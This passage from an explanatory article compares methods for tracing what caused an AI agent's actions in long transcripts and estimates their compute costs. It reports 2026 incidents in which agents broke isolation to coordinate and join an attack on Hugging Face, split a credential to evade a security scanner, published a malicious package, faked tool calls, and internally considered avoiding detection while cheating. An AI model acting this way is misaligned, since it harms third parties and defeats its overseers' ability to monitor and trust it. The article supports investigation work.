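The speed-up depends on having a long target. On HotpotQA's multi-document questions, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds for a context of 4,096 tokens, while the older methods IFR and AttnLRP took 12.7 and 2.6 seconds.

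Doubling the HotpotQA context from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens multiplied FlashTrace's running time by about 2.5. A 30,000-token transcript would take about two minutes if that trend continued, or about eight minutes if the time grew with the square of the length.

Memory is harder to manage, because the method uses the attention weights, which take up 1.8 terabytes for the transcript. FlashTrace can recalculate them one layer at a time instead of storing them all. On a 4-billion-parameter model with a 2,048-token context, this cut peak memory from 35 to 13 gigabytes and made the method 42% slower. For the transcript, the software would also have to process each layer's weights in blocks, as FlashAttention does.

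### How accurate are the scores?

The clearest evidence for FlashTrace comes from tasks where the researchers know which prompt tokens the model needs. For each task, the table gives the recovery rates of FlashTrace and the best of five other methods. All contexts had 1,024 tokens.

| Task | FlashTrace | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Find two hidden facts | 48.3% | 47.1% |
| Find eight hidden facts | 7.5% | 7.6% |
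| Find two values stored under one name | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| Follow a variable through six assignments | 65.9% | 20.2% |
| Follow a variable through ten assignments | 51.4% | 17.3% |
| HotpotQA | 38.4% | 33.5% |

FlashTrace did far better than the alternatives when the model had to follow a chain of assignments, and about as well as the best of them when it only had to find a few facts. With eight facts, every method did worse than a random ranking. Pan and colleagues say FlashTrace works best when the evidence is concentrated in a few places, and advise treating its scores as a rough guide when many tokens each contribute a little.

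On questions without known key tokens, the researchers used a deletion test. They masked the highest-scoring prompt tokens first, in steps of 5%, and averaged the probability that the model still gave to its original reasoning and answer. A lower average is better because it means the masked tokens mattered. On competition mathematics, FlashTrace and IFR scored almost the same, at 0.348 and 0.354. On MorehopQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, FlashTrace scored 0.128 and IFR 0.146.

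The second hop did not improve that result. FlashTrace scored 0.127 on MorehopQA with only the first hop, 0.128 with two hops and 0.133 with four. A related score, which also measures whether the size of the credit matches the size of the effect, improved only from 0.209 to 0.205 with the second hop. These numbers don't support Pan and colleagues' claim that the second hop "significantly improves faithfulness". The second hop may still explain the large gains on variable tracking, since that task depends on following a chain, but the paper doesn't report the recovery rates without it.

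They also compared FlashTrace with an exhaustive version that traces credit through every reasoning token separately. On MorehopQA, the exhaustive version took 11.2 seconds and FlashTrace took 0.72. The exhaustive version scored 0.116 on the deletion test, so treating the reasoning as one span made the result about 10% worse. That loss is reasonable for a sixteenfold speedup, though the speedup is much smaller than the "hours to seconds" in the table's caption.

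These tests mask only prompt tokens, so they don't check whether FlashTrace credits the right reasoning sentences. They also keep the original reasoning in place, so they measure fixed-text effects. FlashTrace itself changes nothing in the model and takes the attention weights as given. A high score for a sentence is therefore a reason to resample from that point, but it doesn't show that the model would have reached a different answer without that sentence.

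### The length of the tested traces

Pan and colleagues timed FlashTrace on 5,000 generated tokens but tested its accuracy on much shorter traces. In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, they grouped the test cases by reasoning length, with the longest group starting at 251 tokens for MorehopQA and 399 for variable tracking. Accuracy was stable across the groups, but a 30,000-token trace is at least 75 times as long as either of those starting lengths.

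A version from May 2026 adds tests on HotpotQA with contexts of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. FlashTrace had lower, and therefore better, deletion scores than IFR at both lengths, with 0.036 against 0.059 at 2,048 tokens and 0.025 against 0.040 at 4,096. These tests also include questions the model got wrong, which the earlier tests excluded. But they lengthen the documents in the prompt and not the reasoning, so they don't show whether two hops are enough when a conclusion depends on dozens of earlier steps.

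### Adding up every path

CAGE, Walker and Ewetz's sentence-level method, adds up influence along paths of every length, so the user doesn't have to choose a number of hops. It starts with a table of how much each earlier sentence influenced each generated sentence, which almost any attribution method can produce. It replaces negative values with zero and rescales each row to add up to 1. It then applies the same sum as circuit tracing (A + A² + A³ + …) to this table, with sentences in place of features.

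Suppose every later hop in the light-bulb example divided its credit as the second one did, with 0.40 and 0.10 going to the two phrases and 0.50 to earlier reasoning. Adding up every path would then give "Seven boxes of 12" a credit of 0.69 and "Uses 20" a credit of 0.31, and leave none on the reasoning.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. CAGE beat direct attribution in all 120 deletion tests, by 11% to 16% on average depending on the tests. They also inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and counted how many of the relevant sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE raised this measure by 40% on average, with gains in 17 of 20 comparisons.

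CAGE was also tested on MorehopQA, where following paths through the reasoning helped some methods but not FlashTrace. For example, with one sentence masked at a time on Qwen3-8B, CAGE improved the deletion score from 0.305 to 0.230 (lower is better). The benefit seems to depend on how much the direct scores miss.

For the transcript's 1,000 sentences, the table has a million entries. A computer can add up all the paths in a fraction of a second, but filling in the table takes about half an hour with AttriCoT. Walker and Ewetz report no running times, and their test questions are short.

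The rescaling also gives no credit to a sentence that made a later one less likely, although ruling out an idea can be an important step. Walker and Ewetz found that allowing negative values made the totals unstable. Because every row adds up to 1, all the credit for an answer eventually returns to the prompt. If the model happened to choose one of two equally likely plans, and that choice decided the answer, the prompt would still get all the credit, whereas resampling would show that the same prompt often led to a different answer.

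### Later methods

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the sum over paths to models that read images in *Tracing the Evidence*. They argue that FlashTrace's few hops miss evidence that reaches the answer through many weak paths. In one example, the important part of the picture is an officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked it 164th of 176 image patches, following the strongest path ranked it 51st, and adding up all paths ranked it second.

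VTRACE did better than FlashTrace in a deletion test on image patches from the MMStar benchmark, scoring 0.352 against 0.394 (lower is better). Part of this gain may come from a separate change, because VTRACE also subtracts what all the patches have in common before scoring them.

VTRACE also fills in a complete token-to-token table, which FlashTrace avoids. This takes little computation because VTRACE replaces proximity with a dot product, which a program can calculate from a head's short value vectors (128 numbers each in the example model) without expanding them to the full width. By the same arithmetic as before, building the table for the 30,000-token transcript would take about as much computation as the attention in one forward pass, or about 0.6 seconds, and the table would take up 1.8 gigabytes. A complete table for a long trace is feasible in principle, although nobody has shown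 that its scores are accurate at that length.

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces credit between turns of a conversation, where a turn is a single message or tool result. The method finds the three earlier turns that most influenced a statement, then repeats the search for each of those turns until it reaches something the user wrote. When it reaches a tool result, it continues from the request that produced that result. In one example, an airline agent promises that travel insurance will cover a refund. Direct attribution points to the cancellation record, which doesn't mention insurance, while the recursive method finds the health reason the customer gave.

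Across four models, direct attribution found 11% to 38% of the original sources, and the recursive method found 82% to 94%. Other language models wrote the reference answers, and people checked only a sample. The score therefore measures whether a method finds the sources that a careful reader would expect, which may differ from those the model used. A method can score well without any information from inside the model. When Tang and colleagues replaced attribution with a simple comparison of text similarity in a control experiment, the recursive method still found 76.5% of the sources in one set of conversations.

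Tang and colleagues warn that the number of attribution calls can grow exponentially with depth, so three sources per turn and a depth of eight could mean several thousand. But the method explains each turn at most once, so a transcript with 50 agent steps needs at most about 50 calls. When the scores come from attention weights, one pass over the transcript could in principle produce all the scores, because the weights at each turn don't depend on anything written later.

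## What can be done with a long agent transcript?

With the model's weights and under two hours of GPU time, a researcher can find the passages of a 30,000-token transcript that most influenced one action and estimate when that action became likely. Investigators of the 2026 agent incidents had far longer transcripts, and in the largest case they couldn't run the main model. They relied mostly on other language models to read the transcripts.

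### How investigators studied the 2026 incidents

Three cases show why developers need to explain what an agent did:

- METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,200 OpenAI agents that found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity test in July, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.
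- OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another model that split an access credential into two pieces so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it.
- Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it.

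METR evaluates AI models independently of their developers. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. Many were several million tokens long. The team ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over all of them twelve times, each time to look for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. Other copies of the model then read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, and wrote reports, which the researchers spot-checked.

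OpenAI eventually let the team process 400 million tokens a minute. If the transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, reading them all once at that rate would take about 16 minutes, and reading them all twelve times would take a little over three hours. METR estimates that the whole investigation used about $400,000 of API credits. By contrast, patching every layer at every position of one such transcript, split into 25 windows of 200,000 tokens, would take about 1.5 million GPU-hours with the 8-billion-parameter example model.

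None of the main analyses that METR describes examined activations. METR also couldn't resample most of the agents in the attack, because about 95% of them ran on a single research model that it couldn't query. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

METR reports problems with having AI agents read the transcripts. One agent missed a large amount of data for a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR couldn't rule out deliberate deception, since copies of Sol had taken part in the attack.

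The team traced some links between agents by having an AI agent search the transcripts for whoever wrote each of 100 randomly sampled messages. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely author for six more. Searches like this can show who wrote or read a message, but not whether an agent would have acted differently without it.

The Mythos 5 case shows what an intervention can add to reading a transcript. In July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic concluded, largely from the model's stated reasoning, that the model believed the registry was part of a simulation. For a later assessment, Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic now considers the model's actions consistent with knowing that it was on the real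 internet.

That experiment changed text, not activations, and measured a regenerated effect. It is good evidence that the model's actions didn't depend on a confident belief that it was in a simulation. How much more it shows depends partly on which text was changed. Macar and colleagues found that models often ignore sentences inserted into their reasoning, so editing a tool result would probably be a fairer test than editing a thought. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the assessment also used resampling and activation analysis, which could mean either reading activations or changing them.

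### What agents add to the cost

Tool results take up about a third of an ordinary coding transcript, judging by the averages given earlier. The model didn't write these tokens, so a researcher can't resample them. She has to delete or rewrite them, and a rewritten result must still be consistent with the rest of the transcript. If she changes an error message, the file the agent opens next should contain the new error.

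Fixed-text effects are also harder to interpret in an agent transcript than in a reasoning trace. If a patch would make the agent open a different file, the stored transcript still contains the contents of the file it originally opened.

An action may also depend on many earlier steps at once. In the divided credential case, OpenAI points out that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. A researcher therefore has to decide what to explain. She could score the command that joined the two pieces, but the decision to get around the scanner came earlier and may not correspond to any single token.

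A researcher may also want to know why an earlier passage had no influence. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. A researcher could check for this by blocking attention to the instruction and running the model once more over the transcript, which would take about two seconds for 30,000 tokens. The change in the probability of each later action would show whether the instruction's direct influence fades. The test would miss any influence the instruction had through the agent's own notes.

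#### Summaries and lost memory

An agent that runs for days produces more text than its model can read at once. One common solution is to replace older text with a summary and continue from there. The model then no longer has the activations for the older text, and only the words of the summary carry information forward. If the later text is held fixed, patching any position before the summary has exactly zero effect on any action after the summary, even if the text at that position led to the action.

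A researcher can still trace the action back in two stages. She first finds which sentences of the summary influenced the action, then which parts of the older text influenced those sentences. Sweeping every layer and position takes about 4,700 GPU-hours for five windows of 40,000 tokens, compared with 61,000 for a single context of 200,000 tokens. But each summary sentence she wants to explain needs its own sweep.

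Some transcripts also have gaps. In the Hugging Face case, resets of the agents' containers (the isolated environments where they ran commands) erased parts of the record and returned agents' memory to an earlier state. One agent found messages that it did not remember sending. No analysis of its remaining transcript can recover the reasoning behind them.

#### Replaying the environment

To regenerate one step of an agent's work, a researcher needs a source of results for the agent's commands. She can restore the original environment, build an imitation, or have another language model write plausible tool results. The last option is the easiest, but the model's results may differ from what the real tools would have returned. Some original environments no longer exist in the same form. By the end of the Hugging Face incident, for example, the credentials that agents had used no longer worked,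 and nobody could responsibly repeat the attack on live systems.

OpenAI replayed a small set of environments in which its long-running model had misbehaved, with new safeguards added. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the model may not repeat the same action in a replay, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction.

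That randomness makes rare actions hard to study. If an agent takes some action in 10% of replays and a change to the transcript halves that rate, a researcher needs about 430 replays with the change and 430 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. noze reports that the sessions behind Anthropic's incidents ran for 10 to 34 hours of active work. At ten hours each, 860 replays would take 8,600 hours of environment time, though many could run in parallel.

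Recorded commands can also be misleading in a replay. In at least 96 of the transcripts that METR studied, agents had faked tool calls, so the recorded command was not the one that ran. A replay that ran the recorded command would return different output. An experiment on the fixed text can still be valid, because the recorded output is what the model read.

Resampling only the next action avoids most of these problems. The researcher gives the model the transcript up to one step, lets it write a command, and stops before the command runs. A hundred samples of 200 tokens each take about eight seconds at the generation speed assumed earlier. This method estimates how likely the agent was to take that action at that point, but not what would have happened next. A system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) that Anthropic published in April 2026 lists two similar evaluations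 of destructive actions, one with a synthetic backend and one that resamples transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent.

### Reading activations and changing them

Developers can also examine their own models' activations. Some methods only read them, which takes about one forward pass over a stored transcript. Others change them and measure the effect, and the compute this takes depends on whether the model must then write new text.

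The simplest reading method is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether the model is being deceptive, from the activations at one layer. A dictionary of features can be used to read many concepts at once. The table gives illustrative amounts of compute for the 30,000-token transcript and the 8-billion-parameter model. These figures are based on a dictionary of 1 million features, descriptions of 100 tokens each, and rollouts that average 15,000 tokens.

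| Method | Reads or changes activations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at one layer | Reads | 1.8 seconds |
| Dictionary features at one layer | Reads | 2.4 seconds |
| Gradient scores for those features | Reads, and estimates effects | 5 seconds |
| Written description of the activation at every position | Reads | 20 minutes |
| Suppress one direction at every position, text fixed | Changes | 1.8 seconds |
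| Suppress one direction, 100 rollouts | Changes | 10 minutes |

Changing activations isn't necessarily slow. Like disabling a retrieval head, suppressing one direction throughout the transcript takes a single extra pass.

#### Claude Mythos Preview

Accounts of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describe methods of both kinds. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The autoencoder's features include ones for strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion, and guilt over wrongdoing. Anthropic used gradients to identify which features had a causal role. If these gradients work like attribution patching, the scores they produce still need checking with exact interventions.

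*The Myth, The Model, The Sandwich*, a blog post about the card, describes an episode in which features related to concealment were active while the model wrote code to clean up after itself, though its visible reasoning mentioned neither rules nor deception. The vendor MindStudio describes a similar result from Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English. On a training task where Mythos Preview had cheated, the model was thinking about how to avoid detection, according to the translation.

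These readings can reveal something that the written reasoning leaves out, but they don't establish that a concealment feature caused the model to write the clean-up code. Code that deletes logs resembles many texts about hiding evidence, so the feature might become active whatever the model's reason for writing the code. A translation into English can also be wrong, as the blog post says. The direct test is to suppress the feature and see whether the model still writes the code.

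Anthropic ran tests of this kind on other behaviours. In one set of experiments on earlier versions of the model, it added vectors for emotions and personas to the activations, a method called steering, and measured how often the model took destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering changed the rate, and the blog post's heading for the finding is "Relaxed models break more things". Anthropic also looked for signs in the activations that the model had recognised a test without saying so, then suppressed those signs to see whether the model's behaviour changed, as Yalvaçer describes in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*.

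Steering experiments show that an internal state can affect behaviour on average. To explain one transcript, a researcher would also need to know whether the state was present at the relevant step and whether removing it there would have changed the action. The researcher can check the first by reading the activations in one pass, and the second by suppressing the state from that step onwards, which takes a few minutes of rollouts. Neither check works for a state that nobody has trained a probe or a dictionary to recognise.

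#### Searching many transcripts

Reading methods suit large collections, but even one pass per transcript takes a lot of compute at that scale. Anthropic widened its search for incidents to about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If each had 30,000 tokens, running the example model over all of them would take about 240,000 GPU-hours. According to noze, Anthropic first filtered the text for IP and web addresses, then had Claude re-read the 9.2 million transcripts that remained. One pass over those would take about 4,600 GPU-hours on the same assumptions.

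The number of false alarms also grows with length. A probe that wrongly flags one position in a thousand produces about 30 false alarms in the 30,000-token transcript and 5,000 in a transcript of 5 million tokens. Averaging the probe's score over each step would reduce false alarms, but could hide a signal that lasts only a few words.

### A budget for one transcript

Suppose an agent working on a software project deletes a directory near the end of the 30,000-token transcript, and a researcher wants to know why it didn't ask the user first. She has the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model. Her measure is the log-probability of the deletion command minus that of a message asking for permission.

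She could divide the work into three stages:

1. Patch each of the 1,000 sentences once. She replaces the vectors at all the sentence's positions with average values at the start of the first layer, which removes the sentence's content from the rest of the computation. Long tool results can be cut into pieces of about 30 tokens. At 1.8 seconds per run, this takes 30 minutes.
2. Patch the 20 sentences with the largest effects at each of the 32 layers. These 640 runs take 19 minutes. Once later positions have read what they need from a sentence, patching it at a higher layer has no effect, so she learns roughly where the information moves on.
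3. Cut the transcript before five different steps and generate 100 rollouts from each. If the cuts are evenly spaced, the rollouts average 15,000 tokens, or 7.5 million in total. At 5,000 tokens a second, which takes two GPUs at the speed assumed earlier, this takes 25 minutes.

In the third stage, the agent might delete the directory in 8%, 10% and 12% of rollouts from the first three cuts, then in 71% and 75% from the last two. Something between the third and fourth cuts must have made the deletion likely. Running rollouts from five more cuts within that stretch would narrow down the location in about another 20 minutes.

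The first two stages measure only fixed-text effects, so they can miss an early plan. Spacing the cuts evenly has an advantage over cutting around the top-ranked sentences because cuts chosen from those stages' results could miss the plan too.

| Stage | GPU time | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 sentences | 30 minutes | Repeated facts, opposite effects within a sentence, early plans |
| 20 sentences at 32 layers | 19 minutes | Everything outside the 20 sentences, and the heads and tokens responsible |
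| 100 rollouts from 5 steps | 50 minutes | Small changes in the rate, and which activations caused a large one |

The total is about 100 minutes of GPU time, nearly 300 times less than the 480 GPU-hours for the full sweep. The sweep would give far more detail, because it measures each position and layer separately, but it would still miss repeated facts and regenerated effects.

A few more minutes of random removal could reveal a repeated fact, and attribution patching would add a second list of candidates in seconds. In the third stage, with 100 rollouts per cut, a rise from 12% to 71% is clear, but a rise from 8% to 12% is within sampling error.

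The GPU time estimated for the third stage is optimistic. At the slower generation speed calculated earlier for long traces, the stage would take 14 GPU-hours. Running the tools may take even longer. If the transcript has 50 steps and each takes 30 seconds of tool time, 500 rollouts with an average of 25 steps left need about 104 hours of environment time. With a hundred copies of the environment running at once, this takes roughly an hour.

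For a 200,000-token transcript, the same plan takes about 75 GPU-hours, including 63 for the first stage. Patching 1,000 passages of 200 tokens in that stage, instead of 6,667 sentences, would reduce it to under 10 GPU-hours but give a coarser result. Nobody has published a test of the whole procedure on a real agent transcript, so these figures show only that the compute is affordable.

### What outsiders can't do with closed models

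Almost everything in that plan requires the model's weights. An ordinary API takes and returns text, so an outside researcher can't patch a closed model, compute its gradients, train a probe on it or steer it. For the most capable closed models, only the developer and people it gives access to can run the first two stages.

A user may not have the full transcript. METR (2026) sorts the material it handles by sensitivity. Transcripts from public models require only ordinary API keys, while hidden reasoning, unreleased models and models without their usual safeguards require special ones. A user who sees an agent's actions but not its raw reasoning is missing much of what caused those actions, and she can't resample from the middle of the reasoning.

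With only an API, she can still delete passages from the visible context and count how often the agent takes the same next action. Developers' APIs may not return the probability of a given text, so she might have to estimate it by sampling. For 256 random deletions with 100 samples each, the model would have to read about 384 million tokens. That would take about ten minutes at 40 million tokens a minute, the lowest rate limit METR had at OpenAI, but much longer with an ordinary account.

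Researchers can do less with published material. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, and METR paraphrased others. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript so others could build on its analysis. Outside researchers can run an open-weight model over that transcript and patch freely, but the results explain only the open model's predictions. Liu and colleagues found that small models can stand in for a large one when scoring passages, but their models came from the same family, and a closed model may have no open model in its family.

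Access also limits which questions an investigation can answer. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse under other circumstances, which would require new runs of a model that OpenAI had locked away. It also did not cover how training had produced the agents' behaviour, and the transcripts may not contain the answer. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the research agents had trained while an unintended message board was available to them. Patching a transcript could show that an agent responded strongly to other agents' messages, but not that training had taught it to.

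The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including the search for causes in training, could take weeks or months. In July, Anthropic was discussing a review in which METR would receive all the transcripts and sampling access to the models involved. METR could then edit a transcript and regenerate what follows, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but sampling access alone wouldn't let it test which activations were responsible.
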